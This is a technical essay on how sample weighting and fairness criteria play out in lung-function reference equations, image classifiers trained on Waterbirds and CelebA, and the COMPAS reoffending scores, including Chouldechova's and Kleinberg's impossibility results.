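Predicting deaths is a weak test of a reference equation. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tried a deliberately absurd equation that assigned the same healthy FEV1 to everybody, whatever their age, sex or height. They measured how often a person who died within ten years had a lower score than a person who survived. This was true for 60% of pairs with the race-specific equations, 64% with GLI Global and 79% with the absurd equation. The absurd equation probably did best because raw lung volume falls with age, and age strongly predicts death. Similarly, a score that keeps racial differences can predict deaths better without estimating healthy lung volume any better, because race is related to other causes of death.

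Equations that include race do fit healthy people slightly better. In *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025) developed equations from 3,771 patients with normal results. Including race reduced the typical error for Black and White patients from 0.36 to 0.33 litres. They also report that 45% of airway obstruction findings in Black patients were false when the equation left out race, but they counted a finding as false if the race-specific equation disagreed. This assumes that the race-specific equation is correct, which is the question in dispute. The small gain in fit doesn't settle that question either, because an equation that treats damage as normal will also fit a damaged population better.

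### Who changes category

Suppose that among old people, groups A and B have average volumes of 4.0 and 3.2 litres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Separate equations put about 5% of each group below the lower limit of normal. A pooled equation with equal shares of each group predicts 3.6 litres, and its standard deviation rises to 0.64 because it includes the difference between the groups. About 0.2% of A and 10% of B fall below its limit of 2.55 litres. The average is still about 5%, so the equation is calibrated for the combined population but not for either group. GLI Global likewise has wider limits of normal than the 2012 equations.

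Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023), in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, applied race-specific and race-neutral equations to the same test results from 8,431 patients at one American hospital. Switching to the race-neutral equations raised the share of Black patients classified as having restriction, a pattern of abnormally small lung volumes, from 26.8% to 37.5%. Among White patients, the share fell from 22.6% to 18.0%. The switch changed the type or severity of impairment assigned to 30% of Black patients and 24% of White patients.

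*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (Russell, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger shift at a public hospital in Atlanta where 89% of the 7,877 patients were Black. The share of Black patients with an abnormal FEV1 rose from 37.4% to about 52%. The 37.4% comes from the hospital's existing equations, so the two studies' increases are not directly comparable.

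It is harder to establish whether the newly abnormal patients are ill. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) followed 24,662 patients in Boston who had repeated tests. GLI Global moved 19.2% of the Black patients from normal to abnormal on at least one measure and 15.0% of the White patients from abnormal to normal. Among Black patients, FEV1 fell 2.06% a year in those whose FEV1 was reclassified as abnormal, compared with 1.59% in those who stayed normal and 1.89% in those who were abnormal under both equations. This suggests undetected disease, but the differences were not statistically significant, and FVC showed no such pattern.

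The study may also show an effect of the weighting problem. GLI Global moved 22 White patients from normal to abnormal, the opposite of the usual direction, and their average age was 87.8. Their age fits Graham and colleagues' finding that the predictions are too high for the very old, but 19 of the 22 were men, and the distortion is larger in women.

A lower lung function score can help a patient get treatment or compensation, but it can also keep an applicant from getting a job. Adibi and Sadatsafavi recount that in 1978, American rules on cotton dust required employers to adjust lung tests for race to protect Black applicants from discrimination. Because the same limit of normal is used for patients and applicants, moving it will help some people and harm others, even if the equation is accurate.

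### Healthy children in The Gambia and Jordan

GLI's data included nobody from sub-Saharan Africa. Nkereuwem, Edem and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of race-neutral global reference equations on spirometry interpretation in healthy children*, tested the equations on 86 Gambians aged 5 to 18 with no known chronic lung disease. With a suitable equation, their average z-score would be close to 0.

| Equation | Average z-score, FEV1 | Average z-score, FVC |
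|---|---|---|
| GLI Global | −1.62 | −1.66 |
| 2012 "Other" | −1.58 | −1.71 |
| 2012 Southeast Asian | −1.33 | −1.23 |
| 2012 African American | −0.91 | −0.97 |

Under GLI Global, the average healthy child was almost exactly at the lower limit of normal, and about 53% of the children had abnormal results. The African American equation fitted best but still classified 27% as abnormal. The "Other" equation did about as badly as GLI Global, so age-specific weights would probably not have helped much. Both "Other" and GLI Global average four groups, none of which includes these children.

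The sample is small. A third of the children lived with tobacco smoke, so some may have had mild damage, which raises the same dispute about what counts as healthy. An equation fitted to Gambian children would place their average at 0, but it would also treat any widespread harm from smoke, infection or poor nutrition as normal.

In Jordan, the error is in the opposite direction. *Applicability of the Global Lung Initiative 2022 Reference Equations* reports that healthy adolescents there had larger lung volumes than GLI Global predicted, and that far fewer than the expected 5% fell below the lower limit of normal. A Jordanian teenager could therefore lose a good deal of lung function before the test showed anything abnormal.

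*New spirometry recommendations from the Brazilian Thoracic Association* favours equations based on data from Brazilians, partly because the 2012 GLI equations missed some cases of airway obstruction in Brazil. Cooper and Stanojevic defend the race-neutral approach but accept that researchers have included too few people from diverse backgrounds. They call for new studies in globally representative populations and want doctors to reconsider decisions that depend on whether a patient falls just above or below a threshold.

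## Image classifiers: when weights on rare groups stop working

A reference equation for lung function has few parameters, so changing the weights on its records moves its curve. An image classifier can have millions of parameters, enough to fit every training image, and weights on those images can then lose almost all their effect. Researchers usually study this with two tests, Waterbirds and CelebA. In both, a network learns what a typical member of a class looks like and fails on members that look different.

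### Waterbirds on land

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The network classifies each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and 95% of the training images show a bird against its usual background. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the network classifies whether each person has blond hair. In the training images, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on the same problem, lists the groups by size.

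| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Women, not blond | 71,629 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Men, not blond | 66,874 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | Women, blond | 22,880 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Men, blond | 1,387 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified almost every training image correctly. On new images with the same mix of groups, it was right 97.3% of the time in Waterbirds and 94.8% in CelebA, but its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. Average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the worst group, because a rule that used only the background would be right for 95% of the birds and wrong for every waterbird on land.

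The usual correction would give the four groups equal influence. The reweighting formula would count each image of a waterbird on land as 21.4 images and each image of a landbird on land as 0.34.

### Why weights stop moving the boundary

Weights matter when a model can't fit all its training data. The one-number model of the invented forum had to be wrong about either heavy or light posters, and the weights determined which errors added more to the loss. A network that fits every training image has no such tradeoff, because its loss on each image is already close to zero and stays close to zero when multiplied by 20.

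Suppose a classifier gives each training image a score $m$, which is positive if the classification is correct and larger if the classifier is more confident. The usual logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, or roughly $e^{-m}$ once $m$ is large. With a weight $w$ it becomes

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the image's score by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. That is a large change if scores are around 5 but a negligible one if they are around 500.

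If some boundary separates the two classes completely, doubling all the classifier's coefficients doubles every score and reduces the loss. Training therefore keeps raising the scores, and the 4.6 matters less and less. Eventually nearly all the remaining loss comes from the images closest to the boundary, so the boundary settles as far from them as possible. This maximum-margin boundary depends on where the images lie but not on their weights, as long as every weight is positive.

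In a small example, each image has two features. The background $x$ is −2 for land and 2 for water. The bird's shape $y$ runs from −2 for a clear landbird to 2 for a clear waterbird, and is 0 if the bird is half hidden.

| Training images | Background $x$ | Shape $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Many waterbirds on water | 2 | 2 |
| One half-hidden waterbird on water | 2 | 0 |
| One waterbird on land | −2 | 2 |
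| Many landbirds on land | −2 | −2 |
| One half-hidden landbird on land | −2 | 0 |
| One landbird on water | 2 | −2 |

The maximum-margin boundary is the line $x + 2y = 0$. The two half-hidden birds and the two birds on unusual backgrounds are all 0.89 from it, and the other images are further away. The classifier labels a bird on water as a waterbird if its shape is above −1. On land the shape has to be above 1, so the classifier labels a new waterbird with a shape of 0.8 as a landbird.

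Giving the two birds on unusual backgrounds a weight of 100 helps only while the coefficients are small. If a penalty on large coefficients keeps the shape coefficient at 5, the weights lower the threshold on land from 0.96 to about 0.5, and the model classifies the new bird correctly. If a weaker penalty lets the shape coefficient reach 50, the weighted threshold is 0.95, and at 500 it is 0.995. Without a penalty, the threshold approaches 1 whatever the weights are.

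Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in real networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) they had no clear effect. Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained why the effect fades.

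The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights affected the model for more than 100 epochs. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so those weights would still have an effect in ordinary use.

### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues tried a different objective, called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Instead of an average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

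$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$ for a network with parameters $\theta$. In practice the method gives each group a weight $q_g$, multiplies it by $e^{\eta L_g}$ at each step, with $\eta$ a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with high losses thus gain influence as training proceeds.

This method has the same problem as fixed weights, since a network with almost no training loss has almost none in its worst group either. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with two ways of preventing a perfect fit. One was a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than the usual setting. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few epochs.

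| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The penalty and early stopping made ordinary training worse. A network that can't fit every image has to get some wrong, and if each image counts equally, errors in the smallest group add least to the total loss. The penalty and early stopping help weighted training only because they keep the network from fitting every image, so the weights again affect which ones it gets wrong.

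Fixed, equal group weights also did well under these conditions. After a search over penalties and stopping times, they reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group and 83.3% in the worst CelebA group, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 95.1% with fixed weights and 93.5% with group DRO, so ordinary training is the better choice for images with the same mix of groups as the training data.

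Could weights that keep changing escape the problem without a penalty? Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that in certain models they can't. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) Their simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more coefficients than training images. If $x_i$ is the input for image $i$, $y_i$ its label and $q_i^{(t)}$ its weight at step $t$, each step changes the coefficients $\theta$ by

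$$\theta^{(t+1)} - \theta^{(t)} = -\eta \sum_i q_i^{(t)} \left(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\right) x_i.$$

Each training step changes the model's parameters by a sum of multiples of the inputs, so the total change is also such a sum. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such sum fits all the labels. Training that reaches zero error therefore arrives at the same solution with any sequence of example weights, or with none.

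Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide networks. They also show that a weak penalty doesn't help. If the training loss still falls below some small $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The weights can matter only if the penalty makes the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

The theorems assume that training goes on indefinitely, and real networks don't follow them exactly. With standard settings, group DRO beat ordinary training by 17 points on the worst Waterbirds group, even though both networks fitted the training images perfectly. The CelebA results seem to fit the theory better, since the two methods had the same worst-group accuracy there.

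### Discarding most of the images

Subsampling balances the groups by randomly deleting images from the larger ones until every group is the size of the smallest. In large networks this can work much better than weighting, though it would be a strange choice in a survey, where weights balance the groups without losing any answers.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes on CelebA, weighting the images so that each group counted equally. The smallest network got 25.6% of the worst group wrong. As the networks grew, their average error fell, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. A large network trained on 3.4% of the images, balanced across groups, got 15.1% of the worst group wrong, with about the same average error as the small weighted network.

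Their explanation is that large networks tend towards the solution that requires the least memorising, meaning fitting an image through details that no other image shares. Suppose the bird's shape is misleading in 10% of Waterbirds images. That is about 480 of the 4,795 training images, whereas the background is misleading in only 240, so a network that relies on the background has fewer images to memorise. When every group is cut to 56 images, the background is misleading in 112 of the 224 images and shape in about 22, so relying on shape takes less memorising.

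Weights don't change these counts, because an image with a weight of 20 is still one image to memorise. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group once the groups were equal in size.

The two-feature example works similarly. If only one image per group remains, the half-hidden birds will probably be deleted. The maximum-margin boundary then becomes $y = 0$, which doesn't depend on the background, and the waterbird on land with a shape of 0.8 is on the correct side. The half-hidden birds now lie on the boundary, though using the background would have classified both correctly.

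Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* after a wider search over training settings. They tried 50 combinations for each method and repeated each five times.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| Equal group weights | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% |
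| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% |

Weights and subsampling performed almost equally well here, but weights were much more sensitive to the training settings. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, the average across the four tests fell by 12 points with equal group weights and by 1.5 points with subsampling.

Ordinary training also did far better than in 2019, when it scored 63.7% on the worst Waterbirds group even after Sagawa and colleagues searched over settings. Much of the improvement seems to come from choosing good settings, which requires knowing the groups. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of images for comparing models. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered the results by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

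Subsampling did badly on one of the four tests, MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, but most sentences contain no such word, so a network can't rely on them alone. Subsampling's accuracy in the worst group was 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that deleting most of the data hurt accuracy more than removing this fairly weak clue helped.

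### Changing margins and retraining the last layer

A multiplier can have a lasting effect if it acts on the score instead of the loss. *Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) replaces $w\,e^{-m}$ with $e^{-fm}$, where $f$ is smaller for rare groups. The effect lasts because a rare image needs a score $1/f$ times as high to reach the same loss. In the two-feature example, setting $f$ to one half for the two birds on unusual backgrounds moves the final boundary to $x + 3y = 0$. The threshold for a waterbird on land falls from 1 to 0.67 and stays there however long training continues.

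Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, find that in linear models of this kind, a stronger correction improves accuracy on the rare group but lowers average accuracy. In their simulation, a strong enough correction left the common group with the lowest accuracy.

Retraining only the last layer avoids most of the problem because it fits a much smaller model. The earlier layers stay fixed, and the last layer is a logistic regression on the features they calculate. The analyst refits this layer on balanced data, usually with a penalty. In deep feature reweighting, one version of this method, the balanced data typically come from the validation set (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024, *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*). The method can work only if the network has learned features of the bird as well as the background.

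Its results on Waterbirds may be partly due to how the test is built. The standard validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, so retraining on it adds rare images as well as balancing the groups. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a split in which the validation set has roughly the training mix and contains only 13 waterbirds on land.

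*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) presents another weighting method and evaluates it on both of these tests. Much of the recent work aims to use fewer group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) divides existing methods into those that need group labels for the training images, those that need them only for validation, and those that need none.

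Progress in accuracy is hard to judge because scores for the same method vary so much. On the worst Waterbirds group, group DRO reached 91.4% in 2019, 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison and 82.2% in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). A lead of two or three points over a rival method means little. Weights also cannot make up for a group that is missing from the data, as with the forum's silent readers. In the 2026 paper, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 27.6% when the training data included no birds on unusual backgrounds.

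### How large the weights should be

For models in which weights do affect the fit, Asiaee and Aryan derive their compromise between the target share and the share in the data from an upper bound on a model's excess error in the target population. Suppose the data contain $n_1$ minority and $n_0$ majority records, the minority's target share is $\pi$, and the weights give it a share $\lambda$. The bound is

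$$B(\lambda - \pi)^2 + V\left[\lambda^2/n_1 + (1-\lambda)^2/n_0\right].$$

The first term is the error from fitting the wrong mixture, and the second is the error from relying heavily on a few records. The constants $B$ and $V$ depend on the model and the loss.

With 100 minority and 900 majority records, the bracketed term is $0.1^2/100 + 0.9^2/900 = 0.001$ without weights. If the minority's target share is 30%, full weights raise it to $0.3^2/100 + 0.7^2/900 = 0.001444$. This makes the variance term 44% larger, as if the sample had shrunk from 1,000 records to 692.

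To find the best share, rewrite the bracket as $0.001 + \frac{1}{90}(\lambda - 0.1)^2$. The bound is then a constant plus two squared distances, one from the target share of 30% and one from the data's share of 10%. It is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma) \times 0.3 + \gamma \times 0.1, \qquad \gamma = \frac{V/90}{B + V/90}.$$

If $B$ is a tenth of $V$, then $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the best share is 28%. If $B$ is a ninetieth of $V$, the best share is 20%. The ratio of the two constants is $G^2/4L^2$. Here $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters, and $G$ measures how strongly the two groups pull the parameters in different directions at the best solution for the target.

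The formula minimises a bound on the error, which may not be lowest where the error itself is. It also requires a penalty on the parameters and a convex loss (one with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck), which large networks don't have. Both constants grow without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero, so the bound is uninformative for an unpenalised network that fits every image. The formula also targets the average error in a known population rather than the worst group's error.

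Even where the assumptions hold, the measured gains are small. In a simulation with 2,000 records, a minority share of 10% and a target of 50%, weighting the minority to about 30% worked best. This gave a log loss of 0.542, compared with 0.556 for full weights and 0.551 for no weights. Results varied by about 0.04 from run to run.

Holstege and colleagues derive a similar rule for linear regression in which the groups differ only in their average outcome. The best share is $(\pi + \eta p)/(1+\eta)$, where $p$ is the minority's share of the data and

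$$\eta = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\, p(1-p)}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $d$ the number of features, $n$ the number of records and $\Delta$ the difference between the groups. For the same 1,000 records, with $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ both 1, the best share is 28% with 8 features and 20% with 89. The more coefficients a model has to estimate, the more a smaller effective sample hurts it.

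For image and language networks, they learn the weights from data instead. Their procedure fits the last layer with some initial weights and measures the loss on held-out records, usually weighted to match the target. It then adjusts the weights to lower this loss, refits the layer and repeats. They applied this to five existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, making 15 comparisons. In 12 of them, learned weights significantly improved the accuracy measure each method aimed to improve, at the conventional but lenient 10% level. The gain exceeded one percentage point in only five comparisons, and the largest was 5.61 points.

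The gains were largest on Waterbirds, which has the fewest rare images. When Holstege and colleagues used only part of CelebA, the gains peaked with about a tenth of the images. They were smaller with a twentieth, probably because too few held-out images remained to choose the weights reliably.

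## Reoffending scores: calibration, accuracy and error rates by group

The image networks did worst on groups rare in their training data. But a model's results can also differ between groups when its training data match the population exactly, and no choice of weights removes every difference. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, accused it of bias against Black defendants, and its maker, Northpointe, rejected the accusation. Both sides' main figures came from the same data and were correct.

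### Two readings of one table

In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a COMPAS questionnaire. The program scores each person from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts defendants as flagged if their label was medium or high, and as reoffenders if they were arrested again.

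| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders flagged) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders missed) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
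| Positive predictive value (share of flagged who reoffended) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended, then compared their COMPAS ratings by race. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated white defendants as lower risk far more often than Black defendants.

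Northpointe compared reoffending rates among flagged defendants. About 60% reoffended whether they were Black or white, so a flag meant roughly the same thing in both groups. On that basis, Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the same data and found that the ten-point scores were also roughly calibrated within each group.

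Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the disparity was starker when only high scores were counted, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The ratio between the rates does grow, from about two to about three, but the gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11.

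The reporters also denied ignoring the difference in base rates. In a regression that held age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending constant, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This doesn't really answer the objection, because holding later reoffending constant means comparing people with the same outcome, which false positive rates already do.

### Why the rates cannot all match

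Chouldechova showed that the two sets of figures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. Write FNR for the false negative rate, FPR for the false positive rate and PPV for the positive predictive value. The tool correctly flags $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ reoffenders. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $N(1-p)$ people who do not reoffend gives

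$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 50%, it flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and 233 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 47%. In the group with a base rate of 30%, it flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 140 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of 20%. The difference in false positive rates comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

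In Broward County, the positive predictive value for all defendants was 61% and the false negative rate was 37%. If both groups had had those values, their base rates would have produced false positive rates of 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points compared with the actual gap of 21.

The same relation exposes a mistake in ProPublica's reply. Rearranged, it is

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

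The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag raises the odds of reoffending. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The reporters concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score, but their own table gives rates of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. A flag raises the odds more for white defendants, but their odds are lower to begin with. When base rates differ, equal predictive values require unequal likelihood ratios.

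The PPV and both error rates can't all be equal across the two groups, and Chouldechova sets out the options. Keeping the PPV at 59% for both groups and lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Keeping the PPV equal and matching the false negative rates at the white level would leave false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Matching both error rates at the white level would make the PPV unequal, so that 70% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. Chouldechova thinks giving up equal PPV may be the best choice in some cases, and notes that one way to do this is to use different cut-offs for the two groups.

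Some figures in the table reflect a sampling error that weights can correct. ProPublica wrongly kept some reoffenders whom it had followed for less than two years, but dropped non-reoffenders with equally short records. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), fixing this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Giving each reoffender a weight of about 0.7 would have the same effect, and would lower the overall PPV from 61% to about 52%. The false positive and false negative rates would barely change, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome. The correction therefore changes the estimated chance that a flagged person will reoffend, but does not affect the dispute about race.

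### The impossibility theorem

Changing the cut-off, or using the scores without one, doesn't avoid the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions on a score that is read as a probability:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
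- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of non-reoffenders and $y$ that of reoffenders. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

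Each base rate gives a different line, and the lines meet only at $x=0$, $y=1$, where every non-reoffender has a score of 0 and every reoffender a score of 1. For example, if reoffenders' scores average 0.6 in both groups, non-reoffenders' scores must average 0.4 in the group with a 50% base rate and about 0.17 in the group with a 30% base rate.

If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the conditions no longer conflict. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would then satisfy all three, though a useful score could still violate them. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result holds for any method of producing scores, including a judge estimating probabilities without a computer.

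### Calibrated and uninformative

Meeting the calibration condition alone is easy, and a score can do it without telling any two members of a group apart. This becomes clear from the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Sort the cases into bins by prediction. Let bin $k$ hold a share $w_k$ of the cases, with prediction $p_k$ and actual rate $q_k$. The average squared error in the bin is

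$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Averaging over the bins, with $\bar y$ as the overall rate, gives the decomposition that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives in this way:

$$\text{Brier score} = \bar y(1-\bar y) + \sum_k w_k\left[(p_k-q_k)^2 - (q_k-\bar y)^2\right].$$

The first term is the uncertainty, which depends only on the population. The weighted average of $(p_k-q_k)^2$ is the reliability. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so zero is best. The weighted average of $(q_k-\bar y)^2$ is the resolution, which measures how well the predictions separate cases with different risks.

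The Broward counts can yield four sets of predictions for the 6,150 Black and white defendants. All four are perfectly calibrated within their bins, so they differ only in resolution.

| Prediction for each defendant | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate (46.6%) | 0 | 0.249 |
| Base rate of own group | 0.003 | 0.245 |
| Rate for own group and COMPAS label | 0.023 | 0.226 |
| Actual outcome | 0.249 | 0 |

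Predicting each group's base rate satisfies subgroup calibration exactly. With a cut-off of 50%, it would also flag every Black defendant and no white defendant, for false positive rates of 100% and 0%. The COMPAS label does better, but it removes only about 9% of the uncertainty. (The ten-point score would probably do somewhat better than the two-way label.)

Adding ten percentage points to every prediction in the third row would make the predictions miscalibrated and raise their Brier score by 0.01, to 0.236, which is still better than the score for the perfectly calibrated base rates.

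Miscalibration of this sort is also the easier fault to fix. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that recalibration, which replaces each score with the rate observed at that score, can remove only the reliability term, the part of the Brier score due to miscalibration. In the paper's example, half of the cases have a 90% risk and half have a 10% risk, and a model gives all of them 50%. The model is calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 worse than it could be. Adjusting the scores cannot close this gap, because high-risk and low-risk cases have the same score.

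### Equalising one error rate by withholding information

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that even when calibration rules out equal rates for both kinds of error, it sometimes allows equal rates for one. They measure errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, and assume that the scores for each group are already the best available. Under that assumption, the only way to equalize the error is to make the scores worse for the group with the lower error.

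Suppose group A has a base rate of 50%, with average scores of 70% for reoffenders and 30% for non-reoffenders. Group B has a base rate of 30%, with average scores of 65% for reoffenders and 15% for non-reoffenders. To lower the average for A's reoffenders to 65%, the method picks a quarter of A at random and replaces their scores with 50%, the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because half of this random quarter reoffend. But A's non-reoffenders now average 35% instead of 30%, so the gap between the two groups' non-reoffenders grows from 15 points to 20.

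Equalising the non-reoffenders' average scores instead would require raising B's from 15% to 30%, which happens only if everyone in B is given the base rate as their score. If A's scores were any less informative, even this would not equalise the averages.

COMPAS is in that last position. Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise its false positive rates while keeping it calibrated, and found that this would require scores for white defendants that were worse than giving each of them the group's base rate. The counts in ProPublica's table lead to the same conclusion. If each defendant's score is the reoffending rate for their group and risk label, Black non-reoffenders have an average score of 47.5%. Giving every white defendant the white base rate would raise the average for white non-reoffenders only to 39.4%.

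Equality was possible on two other datasets. For predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, equalising false negatives between women and men widened the gap in false positives. In a small heart disease dataset, a weighted sum of both errors was already almost equal for middle-aged and older adults, so the method had little to change.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can reach equality with fewer errors than theirs, but they don't recommend it, because it helps nobody in the worse-served group and makes some people's treatment depend on chance. For COMPAS, they would rather collect more data or better inputs for Black defendants. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) develops the related idea of letting the decision-maker choose how much information to gather for each group. With the same total amount of information, both groups had substantially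 fewer errors than under random withholding.

### Why the best predictor does better for some groups

A developer who only tries to predict well will tend to produce scores that meet Northpointe's standard of fairness, which is calibration within groups. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that low prediction error often brings this calibration without extra effort, but does not bring equal error rates.

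Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor, fitted to unlimited data that represent every group properly, will usually perform differently across groups. For example, half of group A might have a 90% risk and the other half 10%, while everyone in group B has a 50% risk. A model that knows every risk exactly makes the right yes-or-no prediction for 90% of A and 50% of B. More records from B wouldn't improve its accuracy for B, because B's outcomes are harder to predict from the available inputs.

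A gap in accuracy could therefore come from a shortage of data, as with waterbirds on land, or from a real difference in how predictable people are. Pfohl and colleagues suggest investigating the gap with weights applied to the evaluation instead of the fit. The analyst weights the whole population so that some variable, such as the inputs or the risk score, has the same distribution as in one group, and then compares performance. If the gap disappears, the distribution of that variable accounts for it.

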